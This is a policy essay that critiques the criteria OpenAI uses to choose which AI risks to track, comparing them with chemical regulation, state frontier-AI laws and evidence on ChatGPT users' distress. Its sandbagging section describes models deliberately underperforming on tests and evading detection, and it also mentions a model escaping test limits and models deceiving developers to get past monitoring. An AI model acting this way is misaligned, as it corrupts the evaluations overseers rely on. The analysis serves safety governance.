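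The Research Categories partly make up for this by letting OpenAI study hazards whose threat models are still weak, which is roughly the purpose of a low evidence grade. But not every rejected capability becomes a Research Category, and the framework does not require OpenAI to publish a list of rejected capabilities. IARC publishes its reasoning even when it finds an agent not classifiable, so a later group can see which studies were missing.

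OpenAI has a good reason to make its entry test harder than IARC's. An IARC listing creates no duties for IARC, whereas a Tracked Category commits OpenAI to testing every covered model and preparing safeguards. Doing all of that for every hazard supported by one suggestive study would be unreasonable. A laboratory could first put hazards on a less demanding list, which grades the evidence and doesn't automatically require safeguards, and promote them to tracked categories as the evidence improves.

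### Cohere and the immature studies

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models mainly to businesses, required stronger evidence than OpenAI did and produced a very different list of risks. In its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, Cohere (2025) noted that other companies focus on potentially catastrophic risks such as nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication, but objected that studies of these risks were immature and often lacked clear threat models. Research on biological weapons, it said, did not cover the whole chain from information to attack or systematically compare AI models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere chose to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

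The complaint about the research was fair in February 2025. Several of the studies had tested only whether a model gave people useful information, which falls far short of showing that those people could build a weapon. But weak studies leave the size of a risk unknown, and Cohere used them as a reason to base its safety checks on other risks. IARC would call such evidence inadequate and put the agent in Group 3, while noting that this does not mean the agent is safe. Cohere did say that methods needed more work, but its framework has no category for hazards that can't be properly assessed until that work is done.

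One of Cohere's examples also confuses the strength of evidence with the size of a risk. It considers a model that summarises job applicants' CVs in a discriminatory way, and rates the likelihood of harm as high because "there is a large body of research on this potential harm". That research can make us confident that the harm is real, but it isn't enough by itself to establish how often the harm will happen in a given company. Judged this way, a hazard that few people have studied will tend to look unlikely.

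Cohere's framework includes harms that OpenAI's criteria tend to exclude. Discrimination by hiring software is diffuse and rarely kills anyone, but Cohere's framework features it prominently because researchers have documented it for years. Requiring strong evidence favours familiar harms, including diffuse ones, over new and catastrophic ones. OpenAI requires less evidence to treat a harm as plausible, but its other criteria exclude most diffuse harms.

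Other companies have decided differently. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, includes loss of control among its three areas of catastrophic risk. More evidence has also appeared since Cohere wrote. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was not self-replication, but it makes dangerous autonomy harder to describe as speculation. At least part of the hazard could now meet Cohere's standard, but only after an incident, and that delay is tolerable only when the first incident is small.

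### Threats that nobody has named

Zvi Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint, that OpenAI demands too much evidence. In his 2025 review, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he objects that the framework covers only specific threats that somebody has already named and can measure. He thinks an approach of "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed, particularly when the danger is an autonomous AI system. A sufficiently capable system might find a route to harm that its developers never considered, much as a strong chess player wins with moves a weaker opponent did not foresee.

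Mowshowitz had two kinds of hazard in mind. The first was autonomy, including self-replication. He wanted OpenAI to track it, and thought it was developing too fast for immature threat models to be a good excuse for leaving it out. The second was the "unknown unknowns" that OpenAI's 2023 framework had set out to look for. He argued that a category for them made sense precisely because nobody had to identify them first. In his view, promising to revise the framework once a new threat becomes known is a completely different policy.

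OpenAI applies the plausibility test again when it chooses safeguards, considering only the plausible routes to severe harm. It therefore has no specific safeguard against a route that nobody thought of, even within a category it already tracks.

Without an evidence bar, the list of tracked categories would grow without limit. People can invent a story in which almost any capability leads to disaster. For example, a model that writes good poetry could found a cult, and one that gives good investment advice could crash the markets. If a story were enough, a laboratory would have to write threat models and tests for hundreds of categories, and would probably do most of them badly. Mowshowitz accepts that some prioritising is necessary. He was content for OpenAI to move nuclear and radiological risks to the Research Categories, because he considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the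 four CBRN threats.

It is also unclear what tracking an unknown hazard would involve, since OpenAI could not write a threat model, choose a test or set a threshold for it. Similarly, IARC will not normally review an agent unless somebody has nominated it and there is some evidence to assess, so a carcinogen that nobody suspects stays off its list.

I think the reply succeeds against a tracked category for unknown threats, but not against the worry behind it.

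IARC has a regular process for learning about hazards it has missed. It invites nominations from the public, convenes a new advisory group every few years and can act quickly on urgent hazards. An AI laboratory could do the same, and could also give testers time to explore a model without a particular threat in mind. Few have committed to anything like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives most companies scores close to zero on looking for unknown risks.

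The evidence requirement is harder to defend for autonomy, because OpenAI had already described the threat and tracked a version of it in 2023. Restoring it would have added only one or two categories to the tracked list.

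## "Measurable": what happens to hazards that the available tests cannot capture

A hazard with a convincing pathway to disaster still fails OpenAI's second criterion if no test closely tracks its potential for severe harm.

### Why a threshold needs a reading

To track a hazard, OpenAI has to compare each major model with a threshold, which requires a test. Without one, it would have to put expensive safeguards on every model or wait until something went wrong. OpenAI therefore wants tests with "high precision and high recall". High precision means that the models a test flags have crossed the threshold, so OpenAI doesn't hold up harmless ones. High recall means that the test flags nearly all the models that have crossed it, so few dangerous ones get through.

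Setting the score in advance also makes it harder for a company to explain away an inconvenient result just before a launch. A bad test can be worse than no test, because the company may treat a pass as evidence of safety.

The drawback is that a hazard can fail the "measurable" criterion for lack of a test, however dangerous it is. The wording is somewhat flexible, since OpenAI only has to be able to construct a test, even if none exists yet. In practice, the company still leaves some capabilities untracked because it can't yet measure them rigorously.

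Once OpenAI tracks a hazard, uncertainty about it leads to more safeguards. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. But a hazard that goes untracked because OpenAI is unsure how to measure it has no threshold to cross.

### The Stockholm Convention's figures

Chemical regulators have a similar problem, and their rules include one way around it. The Stockholm Convention is a treaty that restricts persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that break down very slowly, spread across the world, build up in animals and cause harm. When a country proposes adding a chemical to the treaty, a committee of experts first screens it for the four properties set out in Annex D, *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*.

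| Property | Figure | Other ways to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life over two months in water, or over six months in soil or sediment | Evidence that the chemical is otherwise persistent enough |
| Bioaccumulation | Bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor over 5,000 in aquatic species or, without such data, log Kow over 5 | Other reasons for concern, such as high accumulation in other species or high toxicity; monitoring data from wildlife |
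| Long-range transport | Half-life in air over two days, if the chemical travels significantly by air | Worrying levels measured far from the source; monitoring data showing that transport may have occurred |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm, or toxicity data that indicate potential harm |

The half-life is the time it takes for half of the chemical to disappear. The bioconcentration factor is the chemical's concentration in an animal divided by its concentration in the surrounding water, so a fish with a factor of 5,000 contains the chemical at 5,000 times the concentration in the water. This factor covers uptake from water, mainly through the gills, and the bioaccumulation factor also includes uptake from food.

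Kow, the octanol-water partition coefficient, is a cheaper substitute. A chemist mixes the substance with water and octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat, and measures how much ends up in each. A log Kow of 5 means the concentration in the octanol is 100,000 times higher than in the water. The method works well for pollutants such as PCBs, which dissolve in fat.

Properties with numerical thresholds are easier to include in a routine check. The *Pesticide Registration Toolkit*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), has a tool for identifying highly hazardous pesticides. The tool includes Annex D's criteria for persistence and bioaccumulation but leaves out long-range transport and adverse effects. FAO explains that Annex D sets no explicit parameters for these two and that they are partly subjective, so regulators must assess them separately.

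### How PFOS got in

PFOS (perfluorooctane sulfonate) repels both water and grease. Manufacturers used it and related substances in carpets, paper packaging and firefighting foam. Sweden proposed adding PFOS to the convention in July 2005.

Persistence was easy to establish because PFOS had not broken down in any of the tests, but bioaccumulation was harder. PFOS binds to proteins in the blood and liver instead of settling in fat as PCBs do, so octanol, which stands in for fat in the Kow test, represents the wrong tissue. PFOS also collects at the boundary between liquids, as a detergent does, which makes the test meaningless.

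The fish tests produced figures, but all were well below the threshold of 5,000. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee's *Decision POPRC-1/7 on perfluorooctane sulfonate* (November 2005) gives bioconcentration factors of 240 to 1,300 once levels in the fish had stabilised, and up to 2,796 by another method of estimation.

The committee nevertheless concluded that PFOS met the bioaccumulation criterion, using the alternative forms of evidence in Annex D. It noted that animals eliminate PFOS very slowly, that low doses had harmed the development of young rats, and that monitoring showed PFOS building up in land and marine mammals. It also considered the bioconcentration factor a poor guide here because aquatic animals take in PFOS with their food.

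A year later the committee adopted a longer risk profile, which Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare attached to its own summary, *ペルフルオロオクタンスルホン酸の危険性の概要* (2009). Polar bears in the Canadian Arctic had more PFOS in their livers than any other known individual organohalogen, the broad class of chemicals that includes PFOS. The concentration was more than 160 times that in the seals they eat. The committee cautioned that such ratios are uncertain, since species differ in how strongly the proteins in a given organ bind PFOS. But an error in the ratio would not explain how so much PFOS had reached bears living far from any factory.

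The fish test's failure was more dangerous than the Kow test's. Anyone could see that the Kow test had produced no usable result, but the fish test gave a normal-looking number below the cut-off. A different measurement in fish might have avoided the problem. *Risk to human health related to the presence of perfluorooctane sulfonic acid*, a European assessment, cites a field study of Baltic herring in which the log bioaccumulation factor for PFOS was 4.11. That is a factor of about 13,000, more than twice the cut-off.

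Countries listed PFOS for global restriction in 2009, according to IPEN's *PFHxS*, a paper from a network of environmental groups. By then much of the damage could not be undone. The American company 3M had made an estimated 13,670 tonnes of the main starting material for PFOS between 1985 and 2002, and the only known way to destroy the chemical was to burn it at high temperature. The alternatives in Annex D let the committee act on evidence the standard tests had missed, but the polar bear data existed only because PFOS had already reached the Arctic.

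### Animals that breathe air

The cut-offs also miss some chemicals that are more ordinary than PFOS. In *Food web-specific biomagnification of persistent organic pollutants*, Kelly, Ikonomou and colleagues (2007) studied substances with a Kow between 100 and 100,000, too low for regulators to consider them bioaccumulative. These substances do not become more concentrated from prey to predator in fish, because they pass out of the fish into the water. Birds and mammals have to breathe them out, and some of the substances pass into air very slowly. If the body also fails to break them down, they can build up to high levels. Kelly and colleagues estimated that a third of the organic chemicals in commercial use had the combination of properties that makes this possible.

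*Bears build up what fish flush out* (Callaway, 2007), a news report on the study, gives the example of hexachlorocyclohexane, an ingredient of the pesticide lindane. Its concentration is the same in algae, shellfish and fish but much higher in polar bears. Callaway also pointed out that the study had not examined how animals metabolise the chemicals. The estimate of a third therefore covers substances worth checking, many of which may turn out not to accumulate.

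Annex D could also admit these chemicals, since it accepts high accumulation "in other species", but only if somebody has measured that accumulation. *The Dessau workshop on bioaccumulation* reports that the vast majority of research has been on aquatic organisms and that far less is known about air-breathing animals. Scientists have mostly studied fish because the official test uses them, so there is still little of the evidence that might show the test's limits. Frank Gobas, one of Kelly's co-authors, told Callaway that governments were so busy with the existing criteria that "their appetite for new criteria is limited".

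The evidence has improved for PFOS's chemical relatives. *Assessing the Ecological Risks of Per‐ and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* warns that fish data alone cannot reliably predict how these chemicals build up in air-breathing animals, possibly because fish can also excrete them through their gills. The UK government's *Long chain PFCAs draft risk profile*, which covers a related group, cites accumulation in birds and mammals as well as accumulation factors above 5,000 in aquatic species.

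Unlike Annex D, OpenAI's second criterion does not allow expert judgement or reports of real incidents to replace a test when OpenAI cannot test for a capability. OpenAI accepts such evidence only later, when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold for a hazard already on the list.

### Nuclear and radiological capabilities

OpenAI gives two reasons for making nuclear and radiological capabilities a Research Category. The first is the secrecy around weapons design, which makes these capabilities hard to measure because OpenAI cannot check a model's answers against what weapons designers know. The second is that weapons require fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. That is a reason to think AI adds little to the danger, so it has more to do with plausibility than with measurability.

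OpenAI doesn't say which criterion nuclear risk failed, so it is unclear which argument decided the matter. The decision is somewhat reassuring if the main obstacle is fissile material, but if it is secrecy, the decision mostly reflects how little OpenAI can find out.

Insufficient severity is an unlikely reason, since a nuclear weapon used on a city would easily meet OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI's remark that nuclear risks are more severe doesn't establish this by itself, because it only compares them with radiological risks to explain which OpenAI will research first.

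OpenAI may be able to rely on someone else to do the measuring. The criterion allows it to adopt tests as well as construct them, so a government laboratory with cleared staff could test a model and report only whether it had crossed a threshold. OpenAI promises to work with US national security officials on how to assess these risks.

In the meantime, it tests whether its models refuse high-risk questions about building weapons. The refusal rate is a useful measure of a safeguard, but it doesn't show how much the model could help someone who got past the refusals.

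The Frontier Governance Framework, published 13 months after version 2, names nuclear and radiological threats among the risks it covers, but the top two levels of its scale for this category describe only biological and chemical abilities. OpenAI now includes nuclear risk on one of its lists but still has no separate threshold for it.

### Sandbagging

OpenAI has no measurement for nuclear weapons, while sandbagging may make the measurements it does have false, as can happen with PFOS in fish. A model that sandbags does worse in a test than it would in real use, so a low score in biology or any other Tracked Category could come from a weak model or from a capable one that is sandbagging.

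When a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on a test, OpenAI plans either to find a test that overcomes the sandbagging or to use a conservative upper estimate of the model's true score. Suppose a model gets 40% on a set of biology questions, but testers believe it could get up to 75% if it tried. OpenAI would compare the 75% with its threshold. This approach is sensible, but it works only if someone notices the sandbagging and has some basis for the higher figure.

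OpenAI's definition covers both the ability to sandbag and the propensity to do it. Ability is fairly easy to test, because testers can tell a model to underperform and see whether they can detect it. OpenAI learned this way that Astra could sometimes underperform undetected. Propensity is harder to test, since a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research found that Sol's accuracy did not drop when it had a reason to answer wrongly, which is encouraging, but only to the extent that Sol treated the situation as real.

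OpenAI faced the same difficulty when it wrote the three-level scale for loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework. A model at the lowest level may subtly underperform when instructed. At the middle level, it can reliably evade detection by various testing methods. At the top level, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out the model's escape from human control.

OpenAI should therefore expect a clean test result both from a harmless model and from one at the top of the scale. To tell them apart, it would need indirect evidence, such as the model's general capability and how well it hides things when told to. The company's practice of treating a threshold as reached when it can't rule that out makes particular sense here.

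Sandbagging may be off the tracked list because it does no direct harm, rather than because it is hard to measure. But a laboratory that tracks only measurable hazards has a special reason to worry about sandbagging, since it makes the laboratory's measurements unreliable.

### Long-range autonomy

Long-range Autonomy is hard to test because long tasks are slow and expensive to run, and the most realistic ones need access to real systems. The Hugging Face break-in showed what can go wrong when models escape the limits of a test.

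Still, testers can measure at least part of it, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its simulated attack on a corporate network. The loss-of-control scale also covers autonomy, and its middle level describes a model broadly equivalent to a human expert at complex, sustained tasks. OpenAI calls most of this scale "exploratory", and a written description is much easier to produce than a reliable test. But the scale is more than version 2 offered in 2025, and OpenAI produced it for a document meant to satisfy legal requirements.

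OpenAI was more flexible about AI self-improvement, which it does track. A model reaches the High threshold if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that speed for several months.

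No benchmark can measure either of these directly. Someone has to estimate how quickly the research would have gone without the model, and OpenAI itself calls the second a lagging indicator, meaning it shows up only after research has sped up. If such rough estimates are good enough for self-improvement, it is hard to see why long-range autonomy should need better ones. OpenAI seems to set the bar for "measurable" partly by how worried it already is about a risk.

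### What developers report at release

A measurement can also be missing because nobody chose to make it. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined what AI developers had published about social impacts when they released 186 models, the latest of them from the third quarter of 2025. They also reviewed 248 sources published after release, most by independent researchers, and interviewed ten people who worked for developers.

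They looked for seven impacts and scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly). The table gives the share of release reports that scored 0.

| Impact | Release reports with no evaluation |
|---|---|
| Working conditions of data workers and content moderators | 92% |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% |
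| Environmental costs | 59% |
| Financial costs | 54% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 points, compared with 2.64 for independent evaluations. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the independent researchers, because a paper about bias enters the sample because it evaluates bias, whereas a release report scores zero on every impact it leaves out. Reuel and colleagues also measured what developers disclosed, so a company that tested for bias but did not disclose the results would score 0.

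Reuel and colleagues attribute the lack of reporting on privacy and on moderators' work partly to a shortage of reliable methods. This explanation is more convincing for privacy than for moderators' work, because a company doesn't need a new scientific method to find out what its contractors pay moderators.

Environmental reporting is a clearer case of developers choosing what to disclose. Models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 points for reporting environmental costs, and those released three years later averaged 0.18. The first figure covers only four models, but a statistical analysis also found a significant decline after the third quarter of 2023. Developers could evidently still measure electricity use, but one interviewee at a company said that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies reported nothing. Another said that evaluations often go ahead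 only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Most of these impacts would probably fail OpenAI's other criteria anyway. But the survey is a reason for caution when a laboratory says it can't measure something. Laboratories decide which tests to pay for, so a criterion based on existing tests favours the hazards they have already paid to study.

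### Harms that appear only after release

Tests before release cannot measure some harms, however much a laboratory spends on testing. Reuel and colleagues distinguish properties of a model from effects on people and society, such as loss of trust, inequality and concentration of authority. A test might show that a model associates certain names with low-paid jobs, but researchers would have to study how employers use the model to find out whether this leads to systematic discrimination. The survey left out these wider effects, so its figures do not show how often anyone evaluates them.

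Monitoring after release can fill part of the gap, because the developer can see how people use its model. OpenAI thinks monitoring addresses influence operations better than tests before release do. The same could be true of emotional reliance. Simulated conversations can show whether a model encourages dependence, but measuring how many people become dependent requires observing real use over weeks or months.

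A laboratory could also attach thresholds to this kind of data. OpenAI already uses past conversations to predict how often a new model will give unacceptable replies on mental health, and it could decide in advance what rate would trigger a review or a withdrawal. The hazard would still not count as measurable under the present criteria, because OpenAI requires a capability evaluation, and a rate of harm among users isn't one.

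Other harms would not show up in the company's logs either. If public trust declines or a profession shrinks, the evidence will be in surveys and employment statistics, and researchers will need to separate AI's effect from other causes. Outsiders mostly depend on the company to disclose the working conditions of content moderators, which are not a property of the model.

Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when the first case could be a catastrophe, such as a pandemic started with a model's help. Monitoring works best for harms that begin small and that the developer can still reverse by changing or withdrawing the model. PFOS did not meet the second condition, because by the time monitoring found it in polar bears, stopping production could not remove what was already there.

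## "Severe": death and damage thresholds, and harm spread over many people

Under OpenAI's third criterion, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A pandemic could kill that many people in a few weeks. A product with a billion users could kill as many in separate incidents, without any single disaster. Whether those deaths count together as a severe harm depends on the wording of the threshold, and OpenAI's wording differs from that of the new state laws on frontier AI.

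### Four thresholds

California's Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise "from a single incident", and in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

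- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The amended text published by the New York State Senate defines catastrophic risk in the same way as California's law. Neither law counts a loss in the value of equity as damage to property, so a fall in a company's share price after a cyberattack would not count toward the damage threshold. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that New York also adopted California's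 limits on which developers the law covers. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to comply with California's law, gives a similar figure of more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. But its definition of systemic risk "includes" risks of this size, so the figure is an example, and OpenAI could count a severe harm spread over many incidents without changing the definition. The company notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

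| | Harm to people | Financial harm | Can harm from separate events be added up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Yes, since the wording has no single-event limit |
| Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | More than $1 billion in property damage or losses | Not to reach these figures, but they are not exhaustive |
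| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | No |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is about 40 times California's for people harmed and 200 times California's for money. The gap matters less for the dangers OpenAI already tracks. A chemical attack that killed 300 people would fall short of OpenAI's threshold, but OpenAI tests for chemical and biological capabilities anyway because worse attacks are possible in the same area.

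For diffuse harm, the single-incident rule matters more than the number of deaths. An earlier version of California's SB 53, described in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries but let them arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law halved that threshold but requires the deaths or injuries to arise from a single incident.

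Suppose an AI agent acting without supervision defrauds a million people of $2,000 each. The total loss is $2 billion, and the agent's conduct would be theft if a human did it. This would clearly have been one scheme under the earlier wording, but under the final wording the developer's lawyers could argue that it was a million incidents of $2,000.

There are good reasons for a single-incident rule. If 60 people die in one attack, nobody needs statistics to show that harm occurred, and a developer can work out when its legal duties began. The legislature was also mainly worried about sudden events. It names AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in the bill's opening findings.

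Some of the reporting duties in SB 53 have a much lower threshold. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", and New York will allow 72 hours. These incidents include a loss of control that injures one person and the theft of a model's weights if it leads to an injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, the developer may have to report it even if nobody was hurt. But none of these incidents resembles a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions while working more or less as its developer deployed it.

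### Two deaths per million users

The following example is invented. Suppose that a chatbot has a billion users and causes two deaths per million users each year, perhaps by giving bad medical advice or by encouraging people who are already suicidal. The total is

1,000,000,000 × 2 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2,000 deaths a year.

That is between five and six deaths a day, in different households and mostly in different cities. The total would pass 50 by the tenth day of the year, but no single incident would kill 50 people.

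On a literal reading of the Preparedness Framework, this harm counts as severe within a year. It is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however long it continues. Removing the single-incident rule would probably not change that, because the chatbot is not helping with a weapon, evading control or committing one of the listed crimes. Murder is a listed crime, but California law treats encouraging a suicide as a separate offence.

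OpenAI has not said whether its definition of severe harm covers harm added up across separate events, but it seems to add harm up this way when it describes the areas it tracks. It associates a High rating in cybersecurity with the risk that a model could automate and scale "the volume of existing cyberattacks". No single attack would have to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a High rating in biology, OpenAI refers to more likely and more frequent terrorist attacks with known agents. If harm from a hundred attacks by different people can be added together, nothing in the definition obviously rules out doing the same for two thousand deaths among users.

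A rule that adds up harm needs a time period, such as a year, and OpenAI's definition doesn't set one. Without a limit, the harm from almost any widely used product would eventually count as severe. A product that caused 20 deaths a year would reach 2,000 after a century.

The result also depends on how many people use the product. If the same chatbot had ten million users, it would cause 20 deaths a year and fall far below the threshold, although it would be just as dangerous to each user. Diffuse harm therefore fits poorly in a list of capabilities, because the number of people a model harms through bad advice grows with its audience, while its ability to help build a weapon stays the same after release. A company might have to start tracking a hazard only because its product had gained users.

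### The Toxics Release Inventory

A threshold in American environmental law has a similar weakness, which officials have partly corrected. The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register of industrial pollution, run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

A facility in a covered industry with the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees must report each year on every listed chemical it handles in more than a certain amount that year. The report includes how much of each chemical the facility releases into air, water and land.

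| Chemicals | Amount per facility per year that triggers a report |
|---|---|
| Most listed chemicals | 25,000 pounds made or processed, or 10,000 pounds used in other ways |
| Many persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic chemicals, including lead; listed PFAS | 100 pounds |
| The most persistent and bioaccumulative, such as mercury and PCBs | 10 pounds |
| Dioxins and similar compounds | 0.1 grams |

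The ordinary thresholds apply to each facility separately, so they miss pollution from many small sources. For example, a factory that uses 11,000 pounds of a listed solvent to clean metal has to report, but a thousand workshops that each use 9,000 pounds do not, even though together they use nine million pounds.

The EPA lowered the thresholds for persistent, bioaccumulative chemicals in 1999 because even small releases accumulate. In 2019 Congress set the threshold for listed PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOS, at 100 pounds, 250 times lower than the ordinary threshold for manufacturing. In 2023 the EPA removed an exemption that had let facilities ignore PFAS present at low concentrations in mixtures.

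The lower thresholds still apply to one facility at a time, so a business that uses 90 pounds of a PFAS does not report it. But they cover many more sources, and they apply only to the chemicals whose small releases are most likely to matter. An AI laboratory could likewise lower its threshold for hazards to which hundreds of millions of people are exposed. For example, it could commit to a formal review if it estimated that a product had contributed to more than 50 deaths in a year, wherever they occurred.

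No one owner among a thousand separate workshops knows the total harm they cause. A laboratory has less excuse for overlooking the total, because all of a chatbot's users deal with one developer, which keeps the logs and can decide to study them. Under a single-incident rule, harm from that one source goes uncounted when each case is too small to meet the threshold.

The laboratory's task is harder in another respect, because it has no record of how many deaths its chatbot caused, whereas a workshop can check its invoices to see how much solvent it used. A facility that crosses a reporting threshold only has to fill in a form, so it is reasonable to set a higher threshold for tracking a hazard than for reporting one. But no frontier laboratory has a general duty even to report diffuse harm.

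### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

The best-known figures on a possible diffuse harm come from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentages of users who show signs of serious distress or unusual attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted two of the three percentages into numbers of people, and the third can be converted the same way.

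| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These numbers cannot be added together, because some people show more than one sign. OpenAI also warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved. As in screening for rare diseases, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the estimates. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million are in crisis, and that a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake, so more than half of the alarms will be false and the apparent rate will be nearly twice the true one. A detector can also miss people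 who hide their distress or express it indirectly. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false alarms, but did not give error rates for its detectors in the announcement.

OpenAI published the estimates to explain changes it had made to ChatGPT's default model. It had worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians, who wrote ideal answers and judged the chatbot's replies. The company trained the model to recognise distress, avoid supporting delusions and encourage contact with real people. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

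The clinicians judged that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, an older model, in difficult test conversations about psychosis and other severe symptoms. The reduction was 52% for suicide and self-harm and 42% for emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so these figures are approximate. OpenAI's automated tests showed a larger improvement over the August release of GPT-5. The new model followed the company's policy in 92% of the hard mental health conversations, up from 27%.

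OpenAI had therefore been running a model that failed most of the company's hardest mental health tests, and it improved the model within a few months even though the Preparedness Framework did not require it to. These figures cover only what the chatbot wrote, so they don't show whether users became less ill or whether fewer of them died.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated its three estimates of distressed users since. Its later figures mostly concern replies, such as its July 2026 prediction that unacceptable replies on mental health would become slightly rarer. In October 2026 it published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. That same month, Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that warnings meant for parents had not reached them. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats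 Too Late To Help*, a very small group at the company could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review.

### Whether the chatbot caused the distress

The same weekly rates could come from a product that harms these users, helps them or makes no difference, so we can't conclude from them that ChatGPT makes more than a million people suicidal every week. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic, manic or suicidal for reasons unrelated to the service. People in distress may also be especially likely to talk to a chatbot, since it is available at night and does not seem shocked, and some of them may feel better afterwards.

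Emotional attachment is somewhat different, because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But a lonely person may turn to a chatbot because they have already lost touch with friends. OpenAI's category covers possible signs that someone is neglecting relationships, obligations or their own wellbeing, and someone reading only the conversation often can't tell whether the neglect or the chatbot use came first.

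To estimate the harm, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who did not use the chatbot or who used a different version. This is extremely difficult for deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 700,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 90 in every million. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 90,000 out of a billion would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect. The 2,000 additional deaths in the invented example, if all were suicides, would raise the rate from 90 to 92 per million.

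A standard formula gives the number of people needed to detect such a small difference. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, each group would need about

7.84 × (90 + 92) ÷ (92 − 90)² ≈ 357 million people,

all followed for a year. The factor of 7.84 comes from the chosen levels of confidence. No trial will ever be that large, and a comparison of ordinary users and non-users would probably go wrong for other reasons, since the groups would differ in age, country and health by enough to hide an effect of 2%. A harm could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold for severity every year without anyone being able to detect it in death statistics.

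Researchers can learn more by studying outcomes that are more common than death, such as hospital admissions, or by studying smaller groups at high risk. OpenAI could also compare users before and after it changes a model, or give a new safeguard to a random half of users first. It already collects much of the necessary data on conversations, but not on what happens to users afterwards.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reported on an analysis of conversations that found chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Users have described similar experiences, for example in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. These accounts make it plausible that chatbots worsen some people's delusions, because they show how this could happen. They are little help in estimating how often it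 happens, since the researchers and reporters started with people who had become delusional rather than a sample of all users.

Some of these cases are now in court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. The company responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

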